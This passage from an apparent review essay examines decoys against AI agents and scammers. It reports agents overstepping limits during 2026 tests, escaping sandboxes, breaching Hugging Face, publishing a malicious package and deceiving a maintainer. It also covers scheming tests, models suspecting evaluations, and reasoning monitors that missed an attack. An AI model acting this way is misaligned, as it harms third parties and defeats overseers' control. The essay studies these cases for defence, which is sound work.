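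A canary also has to raise the alarm soon enough to help. In Tracebit's October trial, agents facing only ordinary canaries usually reached an objective within five minutes. Canarytokens' fake Amazon keys can take half an hour to trigger an alert, which would often have been too late to prevent the first damage. Tracebit reports that in real ARTEX intrusions, Google saw one attacker get from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, while another case took only 15 minutes. A canary would often give a defender enough time to respond in the four-hour case, but only a fast alert and an automatic response might be quick enough in the 15-minute one.

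Even a late alert can save investigators work. During one real intrusion, ARTEX generated 240 log entries while trying to move from a database to the server it ran on. Investigators would have had to pick these entries out from the rest of the logs, whereas a canary alert names the account that used the fake asset.

### Identifying the attacker's model and harness

After detecting an agent, a defender may want to identify the software behind it. Knowing this would let researchers track which models attackers use and tell the companies that host them. *Say Shibboleth* describes fake services that collect this information by making the agent provide it as part of what it has to do.

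One of these services offers fake access keys for electrical substations. To get them, an agent must first enter the name of its model, which is presented as an ordinary technical field. It must then write several short texts, such as a risk assessment and an entry for an operator's log. The agent provides these to get the keys, so the trap does not depend on prompt injection. In a direct comparison, the service obtained the model's real name in 14 of 15 runs, while planted text never did.

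Agents often give false names, especially those of older models. The researchers therefore take the first properly formatted name that is not on a list of common false answers. If there is none, they compare the agent's writing with samples from known models. Let f be a profile of the short letter sequences in the agent's text, T_m the average profile for model m, and μ the average profile over all the samples. The method picks the model for which

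cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

is largest, meaning that the two profiles differ from the average in the most similar way.

The combined method identified the correct model out of 15 in 90 to 92% of runs on the two services that collected text. Most of this accuracy came from the declared names. Writing alone identified the model in 45 to 54% of runs in tests with familiar harnesses and tasks, compared with 7% for random guessing.

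An attacker can instruct an agent to lie about its name. Six models given this instruction gave the false name in 92% of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%. Analyzing the writing alone still identified 77% of the lying agents, compared with 81% of the same models without the instruction. Ignoring any declared name for which there were no writing samples brought the combined accuracy back up to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models without samples, so this correction would not catch an agent that claimed to be one of the other 14 models.

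A different service identifies the harness from how it handles ordinary work. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, and their methods differ, so the service leaks several fake passwords and checks which ones come back and in what form. It also holds a request open for 150 seconds to see how the harness reacts, and checks whether the agent sends several requests at once. The service identified the right harness in 92% of runs among four candidates (Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, OpenCode and Claude Code). Claude Opus 5 was the only model that ran in Claude Code, so some of the evidence for that harness could reflect the model's behavior instead.

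These accuracy figures apply only to visitors already known to be agents. On the internet, a trap also has to distinguish agents from millions of scripted bots, and the tests included no bots. A script is unlikely to write a convincing risk assessment, so the trap may rarely mistake a bot for an agent, but the researchers have not yet measured this on a large scale. Their small live deployment has recorded a few real attacks. In one, the trap identified DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. The tests had covered 15 models and four harnesses, but neither this model nor this harness was among them.

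### Why few organizations use decoys

Most organizations have not made decoys such as canaries a priority. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, argues that security teams treat decoys as optional because major security frameworks, contracts and insurance policies do not require them, and that teams spend their limited time on measures that are mandatory or seem more urgent.

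Decoys also need upkeep, because a fake server that no longer resembles the real ones is easier to recognize, and someone has to respond to its alerts. Zeltser quotes an analyst who said in 2018 that companies saw the technology as "just something else on their network". Decoys cost from a few thousand dollars to millions, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, and large networks of realistic machines are the most expensive. Canaries are much simpler, and Zeltser notes that cheap, low-effort decoys have been an exception to the general lack of interest.

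Companies that sold decoys mostly failed to build a lasting market of their own. Larger firms bought four of the five leading vendors on one analyst's 2021 list and added some of the vendors' features to broader products, so some organizations may already own decoy software that they don't use.

Zeltser thinks AI gives defenders better reasons to adopt decoys. AI finds software flaws faster than organizations can fix them, and a canary can catch an intruder who got in through a flaw nobody knew about. Governments are also taking more interest. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published its first detailed guide to decoys, and the US Army is developing decoys that would make AI attackers use up their tokens on less important parts of a network. Even so, Zeltser doubts that decoys will become standard this time, and suggests adding them to projects that already have funding, such as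 password management or controls on what AI agents can access.

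## Scambaiting and the automated scammer

Scambaiters pose as victims and try to keep scammers talking, whereas a spamtrap only receives messages. The fake victim works as a tarpit, because the scammer spends time on someone who will never pay. It also works as a honeypot, because the scammer must eventually say where to send the money. The destination is often a mule account, a bank account whose owner passes on stolen money, sometimes unwittingly. A bank that learns of the account can close it.

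Volunteers have wasted scammers' time by hand for years. LLMs can do this on a much larger scale, but scammers can use LLMs too, and keeping a scammer's program occupied costs the scammer very little.

### Why scammers need to filter their victims

Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but each person who replies takes work, and most never pay. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that scammers therefore have to choose carefully whom to pursue. Suppose a share d of people would pay if pursued, each of them brings a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else costs C. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

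d > C / (G + C).

If 1% would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost.

A scammer who can guess who is likely to pay does better by pursuing only those people. Let t be the share of payers whom the scammer pursues, f the share of non-payers, and N the number of people. The expected profit is

(d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C)·N.

Pursuing more people raises both t and f. The scammer should stop when the gain from extra payers no longer covers the cost of extra non-payers, so the rarer payers are, the more selective the scammer has to be. In one of Herley's examples, G is nine times C, and the scammer ranks a random payer above a random non-payer 90% of the time. If 10% of people would pay, the most profitable strategy pursues 81.8% of those payers, but if only 1% would pay, it pursues 34% of them.

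Herley used this to explain why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. The story is so notorious that wary people ignore it, and the few who reply are unusually gullible. The email thus filters out poor targets with no extra work by the scammer. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Those that mention Nigeria may come mostly from beginners who seldom make any money.

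The case for fake victims holds regardless of who is right about Nigeria. A fake victim responds to the email as a gullible person would, so it passes the filter and the scammer spends C on it. Herley calculated that a tenfold drop in the share of payers can reduce the number of victims a thousandfold. But that figure applies when payers are extremely rare, and part of the reduction in victims occurs because there are fewer payers to find. Fake victims don't change the number of real payers. In the example above, diluting the payers from 10% to 1% would reduce the number of victims by a factor of 2.4. Fakes that the scammer mistakes for likely payers would do more damage, because they also make the filter less accurate.

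As an invented example, suppose 100 people reply to a scam, ten of them will pay $400 each, and each reply takes $20 of a worker's time. The scammer makes a $2,000 profit. Adding 100 replies from fake victims would reduce that profit to zero, because payers would then make up 5% of the replies, Herley's limit for these costs. If a bot can keep up each fake conversation for $1, this would cost the defender $100.

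### Trials against email scammers

Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022), in *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, built a mail server that collected scam emails from public reporting sites and randomly assigned each sender to one of three reply programs. One program chose from prewritten replies, and the other two generated text with GPT-Neo, an early open model. Of 877 scammers, 130 answered. Chen and colleagues excluded conversations with repeated identical messages, which suggested automatic replies, leaving 54. The better of the two text generators received an average of four replies per conversation, compared with 2.45 for the program that used prewritten replies. This is weak evidence because each program had 20 or fewer conversations.

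In a second experiment, two servers sent messages to the same 374 scammers over 12 days. One received replies from 62 scammers and the other from 57, including 27 who replied to both. Adding the second server therefore drew replies from 30 more scammers and gave the 27 who answered both a second fake victim to deal with.

In *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, Bajaj and Edwards (2023) repeated the trial for four weeks with 819 scammers. One program told ChatGPT to act gullible and ask questions, another gave it examples of human scambaiting, and a third used the prewritten replies from the earlier trial. After they removed what appeared to be automatic replies, 254 conversations remained.

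| Reply program | Conversations | Mean replies | Median replies | Mean time from first to last reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with instructions | 93 | 5.38 | 3 | 2.8 days |
| ChatGPT with examples | 88 | 3.56 | 2 | 1.4 days |
| Prewritten replies | 73 | 3.78 | 2 | 1.3 days |

ChatGPT did best with instructions alone. When given examples, it had no clear advantage over prewritten text in keeping a conversation going. Random assignment makes this comparison more reliable than a comparison between the two trials. The same prewritten replies started conversations with about 7% of scammers in 2022 and 27% in 2023, so something besides the software had changed.

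The times in the table include the gaps between messages, so a scammer who sends three emails over three days may have worked for only a few minutes. Neither trial measured working time, or whether keeping scammers busy saved anyone from being defrauded.

The bots often gave themselves away. ChatGPT sometimes accused the scammer of fraud, or explained that as an AI language model it had no WhatsApp account. One scammer did not believe this and told the supposed victim to stop joking. Another, who suspected a bot, asked it to resend its first email. The bot could not, because the program showed ChatGPT only the latest message. This lack of memory had otherwise been useful, since the bot kept asking questions the scammer had already answered.

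Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, evaluated a system for collecting scammers' payment details. Over five months, the system used ChatGPT to write to 2,638 scammers' addresses under ten false identities. A person reviewed every message before it was sent, even in the mode the paper calls LLM-only. Scammers replied in 1,285 cases (48.7%), and about half of the remaining addresses were already inactive. The paper reports that scammers disclosed a mule account in 466 of the 2,638 cases (17.7%), and that half of these disclosures came within 3.3 days.

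The paper's reported success rate of about 32% covers only the scammers who answered. But 466 successes out of 1,285 would be 36%, and other passages give the number of successes as 509 or only 33, so the actual rate is uncertain. Siadati also works for Cybera, a company in this field.

Letting people edit the messages made little difference to the overall rate, which was 17.3% with editing and 17.8% without. Disclosures came sooner with editing, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9. However, the editing period lasted only 34 days, compared with 120 for the other mode, which left less time for slow disclosures.

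The operator shared the account details with banks, which is probably the system's most useful result. But the paper counts conversations rather than distinct accounts, so the total may include repeated disclosures of the same account, which are much less useful than disclosures of different accounts. The paper also does not report how many accounts the banks closed.

### Bots for phone calls and messaging

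Phone companies and security firms have also promoted baiting bots. The British phone company O2 has Daisy, a bot that talks like an elderly woman. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) lists Apate.ai among the companies whose agents pose as victims. The total hours wasted make good publicity, but they show only that scammers stayed on the line. According to the same paper, the evidence for Re:Scam, an email bot from the New Zealand organization Netsafe, included anecdotes and the length of its conversations. An evaluation needs a comparison group, as in the email trials, or a count of something that hurts scammers, such as closed accounts.

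Older phone bots such as Lenny, which plays prerecorded audio, were easy to recognize. A scambaiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) said that scammers "catch on very quickly." An LLM can vary its answers, but some scams require more than conversation. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes CHATTERBOX, which poses as a victim in scams that build trust over weeks or months. It has to satisfy or evade "milestones," the steps that scammers expect a victim to complete. *Anansi* (2026) presents a similar system for fake job offers on SMS, WhatsApp and Telegram. Its operators monitor the conversations and step in when the LLM's replies look artificial.

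### How far scams are automated

Some scammers in these trials were already using software to reply. Bajaj and Edwards discarded 32 conversations that seemed to involve automatic replies. In the system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated, 12.4% of scammers' replies arrived within a minute but only 1.3% in the next four minutes. People seldom answer an email within a minute, so some of the early replies were probably automatic. These may have been fixed messages, so they are not good evidence of LLM agents.

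Interviews give a clearer picture of how criminals use LLMs. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from romance scams in Southeast Asia, mostly low-level workers who had survived trafficking. The scammers send mass messages, build trust over weeks of texting, and then steer the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform. In one division of about 300 people, 87% found targets and built trust. The other 13% included the senior specialists who took over to extract the money.

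Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and copied out translations, polished text or draft replies. Fewer than 35% described more automated experiments, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. None reported a fully automated scam. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labor was still cheaper than access to models.

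The interviews ended in 2025, so they may understate how much scammers now use automation. They also cover only one kind of scam in one region. But insiders considered the final stage too important to risk on automation, because a mistake could waste weeks of work. This was a bigger reason than cost for keeping people in that stage.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could build trust as well as a person. For a week, 22 volunteers texted with two partners, without knowing that one was an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each partner then asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. About ten volunteers (46%) complied with the LLM's request and four (18%) with the person's. The sample was small and the two apps were different. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so an experienced scammer might have done better.

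The evidence on AI phone scams comes from demonstrations, which don't show how many real scam calls AI makes. *ScamAgents* (2025) describes an agent that can plan and voice a whole scam call without continuous human input, but the calls were simulated. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) summarizes controlled experiments with ViKing, a system that connects an LLM to speech software and the telephone network. ViKing obtained sensitive information from people at substantial rates.

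### What an automated scammer can afford to waste

Suppose the scammer in the earlier example replaces the workers with an LLM. In Siadati and colleagues' data, an exchange (one message from each side) came to about 780 characters, or perhaps 200 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, if the model processes the whole conversation again at every step, ten exchanges cost about one cent and 100 cost about $1. A program can also keep thousands of conversations open at once, so waiting for slow replies adds almost no expense.

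Even at $1 per conversation, the scammer now makes $3,900 from the original 100 replies. Removing that profit would take 3,900 fake victims instead of 100. If the defender's bot also costs $1 per conversation, that would cost the defender $3,900. Each dollar spent on baiting now costs the scammer $1, down from $20.

Wasting a human scammer's time still works, so a fake victim who reaches the final stage of a romance scam could occupy one of the senior specialists. The scammers could respond by having the LLM collect a small payment before a specialist takes over, which would force the fake victim to pay or drop out.

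Mule accounts also remain scarce, because someone has to recruit their owners or open them in false names. An automated scammer still has to tell victims where to pay, and one that withholds the account from fake victims has to withhold it from real ones too. The argument is weaker for cryptocurrency, since anyone can create a new wallet address for free. In those scams, the scarce accounts may be the ones used to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and a victim might never see them.

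A defender may not know whether a scammer is a person or a program, and therefore which resource a conversation is using up. When Gressel and colleagues told three commercial models to pose as people and repeatedly asked them whether they were AI, the models denied it every time. A bot that tries to obtain an account is therefore a safer choice than one that only stalls, because an account is useful in either case.

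### Simulations of bots against bots

Satyam and colleagues modeled a scammer who does not know whether the other party is a victim or a baiting agent. The scammer starts with a probability p that the victim is real and updates it after each signal σ, such as an oddly probing question:

new p = P(σ | victim)·p / [P(σ | victim)·p + P(σ | baiter)·(1 − p)].

The scammer then decides whether to continue, test the other party or leave. In the model, the scammer loses 5 points for each turn with a baiter, loses 20 for leaving, and gains 100 for receiving a payment. The researchers simulated 2,000 conversations for each setting.

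The scammer began to lose money once baiters made up somewhere between 55% and 60% of contacts. Baiters obtained the most accounts when they made up about 45%, because a scammer who expects more baiters than that leaves too early. These thresholds depend on the model's generous assumptions about the scam. At the baseline setting, over half of the real people the scammer contacted paid, whereas most of the people Herley's scammers contact would never pay.

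Satyam and colleagues also simulated whole campaigns. The scammer began with 50 mule accounts and lost one each time a baiter obtained its details. When each turn cost the scammer an eighth as much, it stayed in conversations longer, for 13.4 turns instead of 9.9. This helped baiters obtain account details, which they did in 32% of their conversations instead of 22%.

Automation helped the scammer much more by increasing the number of people it could contact. With eight times as many contacts and the same number of baiters, the scammer held 3,934 conversations before running out of accounts, up from 1,077. Average profit per conversation rose from 27.3 points to 51.8, so total profit was almost seven times as large. A defender would therefore have to add baiters as fast as scammers add contacts.

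The scammer's accounts ran out in every campaign, but the model's assumptions made this likely. The defender had 1,000 email identities, while the scammer had 50 accounts and could not replace them. In practice, the result would depend on how quickly banks close accounts and how quickly scammers find new ones.

The paper also concludes that the defender gains when both sides improve at the same pace, but its "equal-pace" comparison shows only that a defender with a lead can do well. The scammer's ability to detect baiters and the baiters' ability to imitate victims each run from 0 to 1, and imitation is always ahead in this comparison. For example, when detection was at 0.5, imitation was at 0.75, and baiters obtained accounts in 36.7% of their conversations, up from 22.9% at the start.

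Other researchers have had LLMs play both parts. In *Bot Wars Evolved*, Basta, Atkins and Kaafar (2025) generated 3,200 scam dialogues and compared them with 179 hours of human scambaiting. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) ran 300 simulated calls of up to 50 turns, with the same model playing both sides of each call. The scammer tried to obtain a full set of card details, and the baiter tried to prolong the call.

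| Model | Calls the scammer won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 49% | 35 |
| Mixtral | 88% | 29 |
| DeepSeek | 41% | 42 |

In a real deployment, a baiter would have only fake card details to give away, so a scammer who "won" would have gained little. The scoring also rewarded the baiter for wasting the scammer's turns, which matter much less if the scammer is a program. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) likewise used models for both sides of an online marketplace scam, without posting any listings or moving any money.

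No published trial has knowingly set a baiting agent against a criminal's LLM agent. Researchers have only simulated such encounters, controlling both sides. Satyam and colleagues call the question "largely unexplored" and recommend controlled deployments. The case for baiting automated scammers is an inference from human scammers, who disclose accounts to bots, and from the expectation that automated scammers will still need accounts. A field trial could test this by keeping the suspected automatic replies that earlier studies discarded, then counting the distinct accounts they lead to and how many of them banks close.

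## Decoys for AI agents that act against their developers' instructions

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents had made unauthorized attacks on real organizations during tests of their hacking skills. No decoy exposed the agents in the cases described here, though some agents did things a canary could have caught.

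### How the incidents came to light

The largest incident began when OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents worked in sandboxes, which limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. They could install software only through an internal server called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used this server as a message board and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, where they looked for solutions to the test. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. Between July 11 and 13, they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

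OpenAI had received warnings. On June 27, an alert led responders to agents that were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the internal network, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5, after agents had overloaded the Artifactory server, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and tests resumed on July 7, but agents were back on the internet the next day. On July 19, almost eight days after agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face server, there was another alert, about an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Responders found the stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating it.

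Hugging Face had noticed the break-in sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company uses an LLM to sort through its security data, and that a combination of signals had revealed the intrusion earlier that week. The company could tell that the attacker was an AI agent system, but not which model it ran on.

AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the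 maintainer refused. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

This activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts, and it disclosed them on July 30. Its models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched roughly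 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

| Who noticed | What revealed the agents | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | An LLM sorting security data | At most five days |
| OpenAI | An alert about unusual account activity | Almost eight days |
| AISI | An alert about Tor traffic | Up to three days |
| Anthropic (fourth incident) | A search of old transcripts | About seven months |

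OpenAI disclosed two more cases on the same day as AISI, including a break-in at a real website, as Constantin reports in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026). Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What a canary could have changed

A canary might have helped Hugging Face most. On the evening of July 11, agents found several of the company's production credentials, and within two hours they had confirmed that a token for its messaging platform worked. If they had tested a fake key the same way, the company could have been alerted more than a day before they copied its private code.

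Detection was only part of the problem at OpenAI. An alert about network scanning is easy to explain away because scanning is normal in a hacking test. The use of a fake key from outside the test would be harder to dismiss. But the responders on June 27 already knew that agents were using Artifactory to move through the network, so another alert might not have changed their decision. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets less than three hours after the alert and almost three hours before responders began stopping the test. A canary among those secrets would have been triggered too late to serve as the first warning, but it could have limited the damage if it had cut the agents off automatically.

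At AISI, canaries on the internal network would have stayed silent, because the agents never attacked the institute's own systems.

Both companies have since turned to decoys. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 3, 2026) combines honeytokens with "inference hooks", which connect the honeytokens' alarm to the process that runs the model. The aim is to detect and stop an agent that exceeds its task. A company that runs the model can stop the agent itself, while an outside defender can only block an intruding agent's access.

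### Temptations staged as tests

Developers also use decoys before release to test whether a model will cross a boundary when doing so would help it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's version. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside it.

杨 reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (2026) that the evaluation has 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. Some prompts stress urgency or ask the model to search for something, but none asks or allows it to leave the sandbox. Each flawed sandbox runs inside a hardened one, so nothing reaches a real system. The models run without the safeguards of Anthropic's products.

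Siren distinguishes between reaching outside the sandbox, using what is found there, and using it without reasonable authorization. Only the last counts as misaligned. Mythos 5 did this in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. The newer models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, did it in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, but still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32%.

In Siren, at most about one in 13 of the newer models' contacts with the outside ended in misaligned use. This matters for anyone who wants to treat every contact with a decoy as suspect, because an alarm that went off whenever an agent looked outside would mostly flag agents that did nothing seriously wrong. An alarm on the use of a credential would be more selective, though an agent may use a credential because it reasonably thinks it is allowed to.

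Clear rules reduce this ambiguity. When the instructions described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked access, attempts to reach outside fell by between 68% and 96%. Adding a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check of each command reduced misaligned use to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. Such rules also make a canary more informative, because if an agent uses a key after being told not to, the only innocent explanation is error.

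Anthropic chose Siren's scenarios to tempt a model, and the sandboxes had known holes, so the percentages do not estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. The differences between models are more useful. Mythos 5 did worst in Siren and also took most of the unauthorized actions in AISI's runs. In Anthropic's simulated replication of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic built the replication after the incident, and its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

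### Giving a model something to hide

Siren tests whether a model will break a rule to finish its task. *AutoHoney* tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, a model asked to tidy up code might use the job as cover to disable software that monitors AI systems. AutoHoney automatically generates opportunities of this kind and places them in production codebases, whereas earlier tests mostly used artificial settings.

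The researchers supplied a hidden goal rather than waiting for a model to develop one. They introduced it through the model's instructions, planted documentation or cues in the code, and varied how strongly they pushed it. They ran several leading models in four codebases and changed one element at a time. The presence of a goal, the severity of the threat to the model and the breadth of its task all strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect. The content of the goal mattered less than having one, and even an instruction to promote mechanical pencils led to substantial scheming.

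A model that schemes for mechanical pencils may just be following its most prominent instruction, so these results do not show that the models have secret goals of their own. The experiment is more useful as a check on the bait. If a model with a planted goal never takes an opportunity, the opportunity is probably too hard to notice or not worth taking, and nothing can be concluded from an ordinary model leaving it alone. An ordinary model's restraint is more informative when the model with the planted goal does take the opportunity.

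### When a model suspects a test

A model's restraint is weaker evidence of how it behaves unobserved if it knows it is being watched. In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model takes the bait at rate u when it does not suspect a test and at rate s when it does, and it suspects a test in a share q of the runs. The test then measures

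(1 − q)u + qs.

In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves 25% of the time when it does not suspect a test (u) and never when it does (s). If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs (q), the measured rate of misbehavior is 1%. If it suspects a test in only 10% of its real work, it will misbehave there 22.5% of the time. If it is just as suspicious in real work as in the test, the 1% is accurate. The test result is therefore misleading when the level of suspicion differs between tests and real work, and a high rate of suspicion in tests does not by itself show how large that difference is.

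A clean result is also less informative if the model suspected a test. A model that takes no bait in 1,000 runs probably has a true rate below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs and never misbehaves when it does, only the other 40 are informative, and they are compatible with a rate of up to about 7%. This is the worst case, since Mythos 5.2 only considered that it might be in an evaluation, which is weaker than believing it. AISI's figure also comes from a different test, so it cannot simply be applied to Siren.

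Suspicion also does not always make models behave better. In *AutoHoney* it usually suppressed scheming, but some models recognized the test and took the bait anyway. In the incidents at Anthropic, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that the internet it had reached was simulated, and went on attacking it. Anthropic first accepted this belief as the explanation for the attacks. It later reran the model from various points in the transcript with edited evidence, and found that making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change the model's actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased toward whatever let it continue.

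These findings may be compatible if models suspect different things. A model that thinks it is being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks its targets are fake has less reason to hold back. A decoy can raise either suspicion, so the measured rate of misbehavior may understate or overstate a model's tendency to misbehave.

More realistic tests would help. When AISI ran real tasks through its testing software, models could not reliably tell them from the original records. But scenarios that bore on safety, which are the ones that matter, were still somewhat recognizable. The institute found no research sabotage by three older Anthropic models in this setup. *AutoHoney* uses real code to make the surroundings realistic, but a planted goal may still look odd to the model.

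### Tests, company networks and the open internet

The same fake key can sit in a test, in a company's network or on a public website, and its use would mean something different in each place.

| Location | What contact could warn of | What silence would show |
|---|---|---|
| A test | The model will cross a boundary under these conditions | Restraint, if the model did not suspect a test and the bait was good |
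| A company's network | An agent at work there has left its task | No agent used that asset |
| The open internet | Some agent is attacking or exploring | Almost nothing about rogue agents |

Only a test can give a warning before release, when the developer can still retrain the model. But test situations are artificial, and the developer has to think of them first. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within its limits, and the models later encountered roughly that situation.

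A canary in a company's network sits among real work, so a model has less reason to suspect a test. It also responds to an agent's actions, regardless of how the agent describes them. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as a simulation. A canary key would have raised an alert when the model used it. Other monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior in Anthropic's tests, so a canary is not the only remedy.

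The lack of an alert from such a canary rules out very little misbehavior. AISI's agents did all their damage outside the institute's network, and OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face without touching a canary inside OpenAI's network. A company could learn more by regularly having a test agent try to use the canary, which would at least show that the alarm works.

On the open internet, the main problem is distinguishing a rogue agent from one that is obeying a criminal. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events from its attacker and still did not know where the agents came from. OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection on July 20, when they compared stolen credentials and saw that OpenAI's server and the same third-party account appeared in both investigations. A honeypot would usually record far less than Hugging Face did. Palisade's honeypots caught a few probable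 agents, which could have been working for anyone.

Fake keys in public places might work better than fake servers. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, checked what access they gave and posted them to the message board. If the dataset had also contained a canary, a fake key that alerts its owner when someone tries it, the agent would have set off the alert. But a criminal or automated scanner could set off the same alert, so the owner would need help from AI companies to find out whether one of their agents had tried the key. If there were no alert, the owner would know only that no agent had tried that key.

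### Would a caught agent serve as a warning?

One argument for decoys is that catching a rogue agent in the act would persuade governments and the public to take the danger seriously. For this to work, a decoy has to catch the agent, people have to believe that it acted against instructions, and they then have to do something about it. The incidents of 2026 involved no decoys, but they test the last two steps.

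Fortune (2026) called the Hugging Face breach "the first significant autonomous AI hack." Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, one member of the US Congress from each party introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the incident as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI stopped all training of the research model involved, and AISI tightened its rules on internet access. But the bill may not pass, and the organizations that changed their practices were those directly embarrassed.

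People also disagreed about what had happened. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks talk of AI going rogue can obscure the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organization Apollo Research, said the pattern across several developers is the worrying part, because these companies have enormous incentives to prevent such behavior and have not managed to. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the models' power.

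Mitchell's objection is strong in these cases. The agents had instructions to hack, their usual safeguards were off, and some had tasks with no permitted solution. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board. But the objection does not explain everything, since AISI saw the same conduct in some runs where the agent could have solved the task as intended, and no one asked an agent to invent identities and deceive a maintainer.

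A decoy could produce a clearer case if an agent doing ordinary office work, with its safeguards on, used a decoy credential that its instructions explicitly put off limits. Nobody could object that the agent had been asked to hack, and no outside company would have been harmed. A staged test like Siren is less persuasive because a skeptic can say that the developer set the trap and made the violation easy.

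Such a catch might also have less effect than a real breach. Stealing a fake key harms no one, and only the company would know about the theft unless it chose to publish. Staff might also fail to act on the alert. OpenAI's responders had strong evidence on June 27 and again on July 5 that agents were breaking out of their limits, and the tests continued or soon resumed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. A rule like this probably does more to make staff act on an alert than a more convincing decoy would.

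## Legal and ethical limits

Defenders take more legal risk the further their defenses reach toward the attacker's machine. They can watch intruders, mislead them, waste their resources, plant instructions for their agents, or run code on their machines. No court in the US, the UK or the EU seems to have ruled on a trap for LLM agents, so lawyers have to apply laws that predate such agents.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which prohibits entering a computer without authorization and intentionally damaging one. The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 is similar. In the EU, a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems defines a minimum set of offenses, which each country implements in its own criminal law.

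| Defense | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Usually lawful, under exceptions to the Wiretap Act | Usually lawful on one's own system, with data protection duties | Usually lawful for security, with data protection duties |
| Misleading | No general ban | No general ban | No general ban, but bots may have to disclose that they are AI |
| Wasting resources | Probably lawful if it only slows the attacker | Riskier if the aim is to disrupt a computer | Probably lawful unless it seriously hinders a system |
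| Planting instructions | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling |
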